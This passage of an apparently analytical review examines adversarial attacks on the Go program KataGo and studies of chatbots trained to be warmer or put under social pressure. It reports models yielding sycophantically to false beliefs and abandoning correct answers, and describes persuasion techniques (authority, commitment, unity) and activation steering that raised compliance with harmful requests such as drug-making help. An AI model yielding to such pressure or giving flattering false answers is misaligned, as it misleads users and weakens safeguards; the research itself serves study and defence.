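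Even if training on human rules caused the weakness, that training would be a doubtful example of making a program more user-friendly, because playing well under Japanese rules is a skill, and learning it makes KataGo better at its task. The pass attack is strong evidence that a program can lose by ending a game too early, but it does little to show that politeness is the cause.

### What happens when KataGo may not pass early

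To check that the passes were losing the games, Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on a version of KataGo with their patch against early passing. The attacker lost all 1,600 games. The network and the attacker were the same, so early passing almost certainly caused KataGo's earlier losses.

The patch has drawbacks. The patched KataGo won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched version without search, and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits a move. The researchers call the two versions about equally strong, although chance alone would rarely produce scores that far below half. They acknowledge that the patched program's extra moves are frustrating for human opponents.

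The patched KataGo also has a weakness that the original doesn't. A seki is a standoff between two opposing groups that share their last empty points. Whichever side plays on one of those points first lets the other capture its stones, so both should leave the seki alone and pass. In one position that the researchers describe, Black is ahead and has no useful moves left. The unpatched KataGo passes as Black and wins by 8.5 points. The patched version isn't allowed to pass, so it plays into the seki, loses its stones, and is beaten by 25.5 points.

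The researchers discovered this flaw when another of their attackers learned to exploit it. That attacker beat the patched KataGo, which refused to pass early, by repeatedly setting up similar standoffs, but it lost to the unpatched version. Nobody has published a similar comparison with friendly passing turned on and off. A developer who removes a concession can't assume that the system has become harder to exploit, because the rule that replaces it may also be exploitable.

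KataGo's developers later chose a less drastic safeguard. KataGo's release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), introduce an option called enableMorePassingHacks in their entry for April 2025. When a pass would end the game, the option forces the search to examine both passing and playing on, if the search has enough visits. It is on by default in normal play, and KataGo can still pass when that is the right move. The notes give no results against the pass attack, and because the option works through search, it can't protect KataGo when it plays without search.

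### An attack that doesn't depend on passing

After patching KataGo, Wang and colleagues trained a new attacker against it. This took far more computing power than the first attack, about 14% of what had been used to train KataGo. In this "cyclic attack", the attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. It often detects the danger only one move before the capture, when it is too late to prevent it.

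This attack does not depend on KataGo's polite passing. At 4,096 visits a move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, the attacker won 95.7% of games against the version patched to stop early passing and 97.3% against the unpatched one. More search helped KataGo only partly. With 10 million visits a move, which would take over an hour on an expensive home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

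People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 out of 15 against a KataGo bot unconnected to the team. Other players have since used the same idea to beat several other leading Go programs.

The cyclic attack also limits what a test of KataGo's user-friendliness settings could have found at the time. The attack already wins 97.3% of its games, so changing those settings could raise its win rate by at most 2.7 percentage points. A researcher who tried the attack only with the settings on would have seen KataGo lose badly and might easily have blamed the settings.

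Wu began training KataGo against the attack in December 2022. As *Early adversarial training* explains, he started about 0.1% of KataGo's practice games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. Even without search, a network released in May 2023 beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games. But when the researchers trained the attacker further, it recovered much of its strength.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later networks and found a new exploit, the gift attack. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones in a position where it would need to capture one back. The rules forbid that capture because it would repeat an earlier position, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. The table shows the retrained attackers' results against successive networks and the original cyclic attacker's results against the unpatched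 2022 network.

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022 | Cyclic | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |

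The attackers had different amounts of training, so a higher figure for a later network doesn't mean that KataGo had got worse. But training against known attacks clearly hadn't removed the weakness. Tseng and colleagues also put a KataGo network through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for new weaknesses and KataGo learned to defend against them. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended network, then won 81% of games against it at 512 visits with another version of the cyclic attack.

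One comfort setting could make the cyclic attack more effective. The example file cuts KataGo's search to 40% when KataGo rates its win as almost certain, which it wrongly does for most of the game during a cyclic attack. The attack would therefore reduce the search just when KataGo most needed to look further ahead. *Adversarial policies in Go*, another page on the project's website, reports that the attacker won 27% of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo searched with 65,536 visits, and 65% when it used 4,096. If each halving of the search helps the attacker equally, a rough guess is that a cut to 40% would raise the attacker's win rate by about 13 percentage points. Nobody seems to have measured this directly, and the effect could be smaller or larger at the 500 visits in the example file.

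KataGo has changed considerably since these experiments. KataGo's *Extra Networks* mentions that training to fix particular blind spots continued through 2025. In August 2026, KataGo's main training run began switching to transformers, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, and its highest-rated network is now a transformer. The ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they measure ordinary strength and indicate little about how the program would do against an attacker.

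Changing the network type doesn't by itself remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program with a transformer to test whether the older type was at fault. *Vision transformer*, the project's page on that experiment, puts the program just short of superhuman strength at 32,768 visits, and the original cyclic attack still worked against it. No published study appears to have attacked KataGo's 2026 networks. They may well resist the known attackers, as the May 2023 network did, but retrained attackers beat every later network the researchers tested.

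## Experiments that train chatbots to be warmer

Researchers have compared chatbots with and without added warmth, the kind of comparison that is missing for KataGo's friendly passing. They train a model to sound warmer, ask the original and the warm version the same questions, and count the mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues published the main experiment of this kind in *Nature* in April 2026.

The researchers started with about 100,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated to a public collection. They sorted these into six types, including factual questions, requests for advice and requests that ChatGPT had refused, and sampled each type equally. This gave them 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then rewrote each reply as if the user's closest friend were speaking, with instructions to keep every fact unchanged. The researchers compared 50 rewritten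 messages with the originals to check that the rewriting had worked.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations ("8B" means 8 billion weights). To measure warmth, they used a small language model to estimate how much more likely a reply was to follow words like "My friend said" than "The stranger said". The scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers compared each original model with its version after two passes. Human raters also found the trained models' replies warmer.

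Both versions of each model then answered 1,625 questions in their own words. Of these, 500 were trivia questions, 500 invited a common misconception, 500 were medical exam questions reworded as if the user were asking about a relative, and 125 were about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The researchers also made versions of each question in which the user expressed a mood, described their relationship with the chatbot, or said how much depended on the answer. They tested all of these with and without the user stating a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. GPT-4o marked the answers, counting one as correct if any part of it matched the right answer.

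### How many more mistakes the warm models made

On plain questions, the warm models' error rates were higher than the original models' by 8.6 percentage points for medicine, 8.4 for misconceptions, 5.4 for disinformation and 4.9 for trivia. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* gives the example of a question about whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. An original model answered that he killed himself in his Berlin bunker. Its warm version began, "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together", then said that many people believe he escaped.

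The paper gives several figures for the overall effect, and they don't all measure the same thing. The simple average of the four increases is 6.8 points. The headline figure of 7.43 comes from a regression, a statistical method used here to adjust for differences between models and question sets. The two figures differ partly because the simple average gives the 125 disinformation questions as much weight as each set of 500.

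In the same kind of regression, the gap between warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user sounded sad. It was 11.0 points when the user stated a false belief and 7.6 points for the same range of messages without one, so yielding to the belief accounts for about 3.4 points.

The 12.1-point figure, for messages with both an emotion and a false belief, is also a simple average, so it should be compared with 6.8. It is barely higher than the figure for sadness alone because it includes happy and angry users. For sad users with a false belief, the average gap was 14.7 points, according to the detailed tables in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). The tables also show how much the models differed. Each figure below is the rise in errors after warmth training, in percentage points.

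| Model | Plain question | False belief | Sad user | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Average | 6.8 | 8.6 | 11.3 | 14.7 |

On average, warm models did worst with sad users, but this was not true of every model. Sadness widened the gap a great deal in three models and narrowed it in Mistral-Small and in GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five. A false belief with no other context made little difference on average.

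The paper's abstract reports that warm models had error rates 10 to 30 points higher. The average increase was below 10 points on all four question sets, and no overall average comes near 30. The range seems to describe bad combinations of model and message. The worst in the table is Qwen-32B with a sad and mistaken user. The 7-point figure is a better measure of the typical effect.

Press reports then turned percentage points into percentages. The university's news page kept "percentage points", but Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote on their institute's website that warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate". Neuroscience News, in *“Warm” AI Chatbots Are More Likely to Lie*, reported that warm chatbots were 10 to 30 percent more likely to make factual errors. These are different claims. If a model's error rate rises from 20% to 27%, an increase of 7 percentage points, the model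 makes 35% more errors and is about 9% less accurate. The average relative increase in errors in the paper was 60%, so Neuroscience News understated it. The widely quoted finding that warm models are about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief is also a relative figure. The original models were wrong about a quarter of the time when the user stated a false belief, so an increase of 10 or 11 points is roughly 40%.

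### What an attacker could gain

The study did not include an attacker. The researchers wrote five statements for each mood or situation in advance, attached them to questions at random, and never searched for the most effective wording. But their tables allow a rough estimate of how much a chatbot's warmth would help someone who wanted a wrong answer, such as a customer trying to get a shop's chatbot to confirm a refund rule that doesn't exist.

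An attacker would choose the message most likely to mislead the model. Among the kinds of message tested on Qwen-32B, the original model did worst when a cheerful user stated a false belief, with an error rate of 23.6%. The warm version did worst when a sad user stated one, with an error rate of 50.7%. Warmth therefore raised the worst-case error rate by 27 percentage points, almost three times the 9.7-point increase on plain questions. For Mistral-Small, the worst-case rate rose by 14 points, slightly less than the rate on plain questions did. Warmth made that model less accurate for everyone, and an attacker would gain little extra by choosing the right words.

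Flattering the chatbot doesn't seem to help someone exploit it. When users expressed admiration for it, the gap between the warm and original models shrank to 5.2 points.

Standard tests would have missed nearly all of this. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, four of the five warm models scored within 3 points of their originals. The fifth, Llama-8B, lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Adding more plain questions wouldn't be enough, because the warm Llama-8B was almost as accurate as the original on the plain questions in the main experiment. Its weakness appeared only when the user added something to the question, such as a false belief or a remark like "Nothing seems to be going right."

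### Whether warmth was the cause

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the new data contains, so Ibrahim and colleagues needed to show that warmth itself caused the harm. They first checked reply length. The warm models' replies averaged 734 characters instead of 877, and shorter replies had slightly more errors. Adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

As a stronger check, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be curt and unemotional. Across the different kinds of message, these cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Llama-70B improved, and the other two changed little. This suggests that the warm models' extra errors did not come simply from training on these conversations.

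However, training a model to be cold and blunt might make it more accurate, which could hide damage from the training itself. The cold control also left out Mistral-Small, which had the largest increase in errors on plain questions, and Llama-8B, whose loss on MMLU suggests general damage. For the three models with a control, errors on plain questions increased by an average of 6.2 points.

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) made the comparison missing from the *Nature* study. They took 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and trained three models, each with about 8 billion weights, on three versions: one with the replies rewritten to be warm, one with the replies rewritten in a tone suited to the subject, and one with the original replies. Both studies drew their trivia, misconception and medical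 questions from the same sources. On these three sets, warm training reduced accuracy by an average of 5.9 points, and training on the original replies reduced it by 6.3. These drops aren't directly comparable with those in the *Nature* study, because Shi and colleagues scored answers by multiple choice or exact match instead of having GPT-4o mark free text.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause is the mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions, not warmth. Their experiment shows that a similar loss can occur with no change of tone. Their explanation is less convincing for the *Nature* results, because their training damaged the models more. One of their models lost 23 points on school mathematics after warm training and 27 after training on the unchanged replies, whereas the warm models in *Nature* kept their mathematical ability. Shi and colleagues also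 used about ten times as many conversations and tested only small models, while the cold control in *Nature* covered only larger ones.

They also couldn't say much about whether warmth makes models more sycophantic. Their three models already gave the sycophantic answer on the test more than 93% of the time before any training, which left little room for an increase.

The two studies' results conflict on whether training on these conversations is harmful in itself. The most likely explanation is that the effect depends on the model and on how intensively it is trained. Warmth probably accounts for much of the loss in the three larger models that had a cold control. For Llama-8B and Mistral-Small, it is unknown how much of the loss came from warmth. Training the five *Nature* models on the unrewritten replies with the original settings would help settle this.

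The special effect of sadness has also not reappeared. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to 1,664 test questions and compared the answers with those to the plain versions. The remarks changed accuracy by at most 5 points on the three shared question sets, and warm models were hardly more affected than the originals. Emotional remarks made all the models more honest, by 5 to 24 points, on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. These results don't refute the earlier finding, because they average over four emotions and the warm models had different training data from those in *Nature*. But they give developers a reason not to assume that sadness is the trigger to look for in every warm chatbot.

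Ibrahim and colleagues also tried a warm system prompt, which avoids any damage from training. Its effects were weaker than those of training and varied between models. In the preprint's tables, Qwen-32B's error rate rose by 4.1 points on plain questions and by 9.3 points when the user stated a false belief. Llama-70B's error rate fell by 4.4 points on plain questions but rose by 3.7 points when a sad user stated a false belief, so an operator who tested it only on plain questions would have seen an improvement and missed the added errors.

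Shi and colleagues found similarly mixed results when they tried the approach on two other models. A warm prompt reduced GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on trivia from 73% to 62%. It raised Llama-8B's score in mathematics from 39% to 65%, perhaps because a long prompt encouraged the model to reason in more detail, but lowered its score in medical reasoning from 43% to 22%.

### Whether warm models refuse less

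In the *Nature* study, Ibrahim and colleagues gave the models harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and found that warmth training changed the share each model refused by less than 2 percentage points. Mistral-Small refused only about half of the requests, but it had refused no more before the training. Warmth training may therefore make a model easier to lead into a false statement without making it easier to talk into helping with a crime. However, the researchers added emotional remarks only to the factual questions, so they didn't test whether a warm model would refuse a harmful request from someone who sounded desperate.

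Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report a different result. They used the *Nature* paper's method for rewriting replies, trained four models with 3 to 8 billion weights, and gave them 300 harmful requests. Two of the four complied more often than before the training. On a second set of 265 requests, many of them written to get around a refusal, only one model complied more often. One warm model, answering a question about torture, told the user it was there for them "every step of the way".

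Differences in training may explain much of this disagreement. Cheung and Yang set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, 20 times higher than Ibrahim and colleagues did for their open models. They also made up to five passes through the data instead of two. Heavier training is more likely to erase what a model learned earlier, including when to refuse. Cheung and Yang's scoring could also exaggerate the effect, because it counted a reply as compliance unless it contained one of about 30 stock phrases such as "I cannot", and a warm model might refuse in other words.

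The choice of training conversations seems to affect compliance with harmful requests more than warmth does. Cheung and Yang also trained the four models on EmpatheticDialogues, an existing collection of emotional conversations. Compliance with the 300 harmful requests rose from 40% to 75% in a Qwen model, from 60% to 88% in a Mistral model and from 37% to 59% in SmolLM3. It fell slightly in a Llama model that had started at 94%. Ibrahim and colleagues had included refusals in their training data so that the models wouldn't unlearn how to refuse. A companion chatbot trained only on supportive conversations would lack that protection, and its guardrails could weaken even though those in the *Nature* study didn't.

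### Other personality traits

Agreeableness, the tendency to cooperate and avoid conflict, is the personality trait closest to warmth. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) wrote 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and had 13 small models each play all of them. Every character responded to 4,950 messages in which a user gave an opinion and asked for agreement. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters agreed with the user more often. The relationship was strongest in Llama 3.1 8B, with a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match.

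In those same nine models, however, the average character agreed less often than the model did with no character. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with 36% of the opinions as a plain assistant and 5% on average when it played a character. The standard assistant may already be more agreeable than most of the characters it could be asked to play. This would fit Yao and colleagues' finding that models start abandoning their answers when challenged during the training that turns them into assistants. But the messages concerned ethics, politics and personal choices, where agreement isn't necessarily a mistake, and the scoring would have given a perfect score to a character that contradicted everyone.

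Personality can also change how a model responds to harmful requests, though the direction is hard to predict. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that making models joyful made them refuse less, and making them agreeable made them endorse more stereotypes. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), models complied with unsafe requests more often when they played someone of lower status than the person asking. This may be a concern for chatbots designed to be deferential.

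*Making Your LLMs More Objective* (2026) gives examples of assigned personality traits changing a model's safety decisions. A small Llama model refused one harmful request as a plain assistant but complied with it under several traits. It also answered a harmless request as a plain assistant but refused it under nine of 12 traits. The paper proposes a form of fine-tuning that teaches a model to make the same safety decision whatever its personality. With this training, the model handled both requests correctly under all 12 traits.

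How developers create a chatbot's personality can matter more for safety than the traits they choose. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B an agreeable and conscientious character in two ways. The model gave unsafe answers to 3.8% of harmful requests when they used a system prompt, and to 81.8% when they altered its internal activity as it ran. Two other model families were far less vulnerable to the second method, with average rates of about 11% or lower. Ordinary users of a hosted chatbot can't alter its internal activity, so the risk arises mainly when developers adjust personality this way but test only the prompted version.

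### Training for warmth without the errors

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. Cheung and Yang tried something close to the second idea, although they targeted harmful requests rather than factual mistakes. They rewrote the user messages in the training conversations to be blunt and disagreeable, and the replies to be warm and calming. The models could then learn that a warm reply doesn't have to give the user what they want.

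All four models complied with fewer harmful requests after this training and still sounded warmer than the originals. Rewriting only the users' side also made the models safer but lost most of the warmth. The advantage over ordinary warmth training was clearest in the Llama model and too small to be certain in the Qwen model. Scores on MMLU fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points. Cheung and Yang didn't test whether the models resisted false beliefs.

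Shi and colleagues varied the tone with the task. They collected 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions and had GPT-4o write replies that were direct for mathematics, firm when the user was seeking agreement, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. They also made a version in which every reply was warm.

Even training models to be warm throughout reduced their accuracy on the three shared question sets by only about half a point on average. This is good evidence that a model can become warmer with little loss of accuracy, although training on similar questions may have hidden some of the harm. On the test of honesty under pressure, all three uniformly warm models scored 9 to 23 points below their originals. Models trained to vary their tone scored higher on that test than uniformly warm ones in all six comparisons that Shi and colleagues ran. The test has only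 125 questions, so single results are unreliable, but the pattern suggests that constant warmth makes a model easier to push into saying things it would otherwise deny. But one of the varied models lost 11 points on a programming test, and all three still gave in more than 90% of the time on the separate test of sycophancy.

A well-written system prompt may be the simplest remedy, and Pulipaka and colleagues tested this approach on current models. Telling a model to put accuracy first reduced GPT-6-Astra's rate of sycophantic conversations from 27% to 3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64% to 7%. But Gemini then ignored or dismissed the user's feelings in 42% of the conversations designed to test this, up from 5.5%. Another prompt asked models to be firm on the facts and proportionately warm. It reduced sycophancy by about half or more in all four models tested, to 8% for GPT-6-Astra and 25%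 for Gemini, and none of them became colder. The researchers had tuned this prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

Rewarding warmth and accuracy together remains largely untested. In a preliminary run, Shi and colleagues trained one small model with a reward mainly for empathy, and less for the length and general quality of the reply. The model became more empathetic, but its factual recall and its honesty under pressure got worse. They left testing a reward that also scores correctness to future work.

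## Experiments that put social pressure on chatbots

An attacker usually can't retrain a chatbot but can choose what to say to it. Several research groups have therefore left chatbots as their developers released them and varied only the user's words. These experiments are closer to a real attack than warmth training is, but they can't show by themselves that friendliness makes a chatbot yield, because they don't compare it with a less friendly version.

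### Persuasion and refused requests

Researchers at the Wharton School and elsewhere tested whether techniques that persuade people also weaken a chatbot's guardrails. They used seven principles from the work of the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a member of the team: authority, commitment (staying consistent with an earlier agreement), liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof (doing what others do) and unity (a shared identity).

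In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They asked it to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. It complied in 72% of conversations when the request used a persuasion principle, compared with 33% when it did not.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, then ran a stricter test on GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, three models that reason before answering. The researchers asked the models for help making six regulated substances. For each principle, they wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt that didn't. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, 126,000 in all. A language model graded the replies, and partial help counted as compliance.

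Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. It rose for every principle in every model, though two of the 21 increases could have been due to chance. The table gives the averages across models and substances.

| Principle | Compliance without it | Compliance with it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% |
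| Social proof | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | 23% | 45% |

These figures don't reliably rank the principles. All the control prompts asked for the same six substances, yet compliance with them ranged from 19% to 57%, so incidental differences in wording mattered more than most of the principles did. The result for commitment is also hard to interpret. In the researchers' example, only the persuasive conversation includes an earlier request that the model granted, so the model may just be continuing the pattern of the conversation.

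Liking, the principle closest to ordinary friendliness, used praise and raised compliance by only 7 points. Flattery also did little to mislead the warm models in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment.

The 16-point average increase applies to borderline requests. Meincke and colleagues chose substances that models sometimes helped with and sometimes refused, because persuasion can't have a visible effect if the answer never varies. The effect could be much smaller for requests that models almost always refuse.

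Knowledge at Wharton, the school's news site, describes newer models as harder to sway because the effect was much weaker than in the first study. But the two studies also used different requests and scoring, so the change in models may not explain the whole drop. In *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), Meincke and Shapiro report that newer models sometimes detect a tactic, and comply far less often when they do. The researchers responded by making their cues less obvious. The 16-point increase was therefore measured with somewhat adapted cues, though nobody searched systematically for the most effective wording.

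### Objections without evidence

A simpler form of pressure is to tell a chatbot that its answer is wrong without saying why. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) describes one such test, the FlipFlop experiment. Ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, answered questions from seven sets, and a simulated user then questioned every answer, right or wrong. The models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points.

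All ten models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but they all became less accurate because most of them had many more right answers to lose. GPT-4, for example, got 88% of the questions right at first. It changed 30% of its wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell by 6 percentage points. Models changed 24% of their answers when asked whether they were absolutely certain, but 57% when told "I don't think so, are you sure?"

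A model may also change its answer just because someone asks again. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) controlled for this by replaying each conversation with and without the user's objection. They did this about 760,000 times with 11 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On some arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about 26% of its answers even when the user didn't object.

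Huang and Zhang used 240 moral questions to compare a user who states the opposite opinion with one who only disputes the answer. The table shows how much more often answers changed in each case than in the control, in percentage points.

| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
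| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten of the models, susceptibility to one kind of pressure was almost unrelated to susceptibility to the other. A developer who tests only one kind could therefore approve a model that is weak against the other.

An attacker who chooses the question could also gain more than the averages show. Huang and Zhang asked each model the same question 21 times to measure how consistent its answers were. An opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on questions where a model's answers varied than on questions where they were all the same. For Claude Sonnet 5, the increase was 92 points on the ten questions where its answers varied most. These were moral judgements with no agreed right answer, so the changes aren't necessarily mistakes.

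Smaller open models often abandon even high-confidence answers. In Yao and colleagues' comparison of training stages, the released models abandoned between 6% and 52% of their most confident answers after a simple objection. Naming an alternative answer was more effective. When the user named one after the model had answered, the models that had been through later training switched on 61–100% of the questions they had got right. Naming it before the question changed only 12–52% of those answers.

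How often chatbots change their answers under pressure varies widely, even among models of similar size, so it makes little sense to quote one rate for chatbots in general. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that an objection without content changed 0.8% of answers in a Gemma model, 10.7% in a Mistral model and 38.6% in a Llama model.

### The same argument from a user and from a third party

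If a chatbot yields to an argument out of deference to the user, it should be less likely to yield when the same argument doesn't come from a user. Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested this in *Challenging the Evaluator* with eight models and five sets of multiple-choice questions. They selected questions on which two models disagreed and used one model's reasoning to challenge the other. The challenged model either received this reasoning as the user's reply or acted as a judge, with its own answer and the rival answer side by side.

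Seven of the eight models adopted the rival answer more often in conversation than as judges. On average, the eight models abandoned 45% of their correct answers in conversation with a user and 31% as judges. The conversation therefore accounts for about 14 points, and most of the changes would have happened without it. GPT-4.1 abandoned 24% in conversation and 13% as a judge. GPT-4o mini was the exception, abandoning 27% in conversation and 36% as a judge.

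Confident assertions swayed models more than arguments did. Models gave up 76% of their correct answers when the user just said what the answer should be, compared with 16% when a more formal message supplied a rival answer without reasons.

Kim and Khashabi attribute this gap to the casual style. But only their formal message included a request to consider the earlier analysis before choosing, and that request may have helped as much as the formality. A fair test of tone would include it in both messages.

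### Whether newer models yield less

Few studies have given the same test to successive generations of a model. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) did so with Google's Gemini models, whose average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 in version 2.0 to 1.83 in version 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in version 3.0. The first and last scores don't differ reliably, so the models showed no clear improvement on this test over two generations.

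Whether a newer model is less sycophantic than its predecessor can also depend on the kind of pressure. In Huang and Zhang's results, Claude Sonnet 5 is harder to sway than Sonnet 4.6 with a mild dispute, but much easier to sway with an opposing opinion.

Models of the same generation can differ more in sycophancy than models of successive generations. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. Neither rate can be compared with the 46% from the FlipFlop experiment, which used different questions and a different form of pressure.

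### Polite, rude and emotional wording

Studies of tone disagree about whether politeness helps. *No Universal Courtesy* (Kumar, 2026) analysed 22,500 prompts and replies in three languages and found that polite prompts improved the average quality of replies by up to 11%, but not in every language or model. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared very rude prompts with neutral or very polite ones on GPT, Gemini and Llama models. The rude prompts lowered accuracy in 27 of 36 comparisons and raised it in five, but some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

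Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, found that ChatGPT-4o answered 84.8% of questions correctly when the prompts were very rude and 80.8% when they were very polite. They used only 50 questions, each rewritten in five tones, so the difference amounts to two questions. This is weak evidence that rudeness improves accuracy, but it counts against any general rule that politeness does.

These studies measure the average quality of answers, whereas an attacker wants a particular concession. Huang and Zhang's experiment is more relevant because its nine kinds of pressure included insults, which changed fewer answers than civil disagreement did. Emotional remarks also had little effect on accuracy in Shi and colleagues' experiment. Tone alone appears to help an attacker little, at least compared with naming the answer they want.

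### Why an unaltered model yields

A chatbot might change its answer under social pressure because training it to be helpful also made it agreeable, because it imitates how people respond to one another in its training text, or because it was unsure of its answer. A high rate of changed answers fits all three explanations.

Yao and colleagues accounted for uncertainty by comparing answers that models held with equal confidence. They found that later training made models more confident in their answers but also more likely to back down after an objection, a combination that uncertainty can't explain. Uncertainty still matters, since even the trained models abandoned their less certain answers more often.

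Comparing training stages also helps to separate what models learn by imitating text from what they learn in later training. Models gave weight to claims in the question even before later training, so they must have learned this from the initial text. Yao and colleagues found that a sentence mentioning one of the options without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement, so some of this weight wasn't deference.

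Giving in to a later objection is more likely to be an effect of helpfulness training, but the evidence is mixed. Models already did this after the first stage of post-training, in which they learn to copy example replies. Developers often blame sycophancy on the next stage, which trains models towards preferred answers. That stage made OLMo-2 models more likely to give in and Tülu-3 models less likely. The details of the training therefore seem to matter more than its type.

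If chatbots yield to please the user, it should matter who makes a claim and who will see the answer. Shapira and colleagues varied both factors in tests of the same two Claude models and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna. A wrong claim swayed the models more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. When the source and the user backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers switched to the source's more often than the user's. But the user had more influence than a neutral third party.

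Telling the models that only an independent grader would see the answer made hardly any difference. This counts against the idea that the models tailor their answers to a particular audience. They could still have learned a habit from pleasing users that persists when no user will see the answer.

Shapira and colleagues also experimented on smaller open models, removing a tiny set of weights that supported deference to users. The models then became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources too. Yielding to a user may therefore be part of a general tendency to use whatever information the conversation contains.

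Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, found similarly little sign of deference to status. They gave 14 open models about 42,000 factual questions and presented the user's opinion in 21 ways. Accuracy changed by at most 2 points depending on whether the user claimed expertise, said they would evaluate the reply or pressed the model not to disappoint them. Accuracy fell most, from 57% to 28%, when the wording presented a wrong opinion as one the user and the model shared.

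That result resembles the large effect of unity in the Wharton study, but it may have a simpler explanation. The prompt stated what "we" think and then asked what "we" think, so a model could repeat the claim just because it answers the question. Seo and colleagues suggest testing a version in which the user shares the opinion with somebody other than the model.

The Wharton results are even harder to trace to a cause. Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn from human text that people defer to experts and favour their own group, and that human feedback then rewards cooperative replies. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that models were more likely to comply if told that a survey of people supported complying, but that a survey of AIs had no effect, which fits the first part of this explanation. Testing a model with only the initial text training wouldn't settle the matter, because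 it hasn't yet learned the refusals that persuasion would have to overcome.

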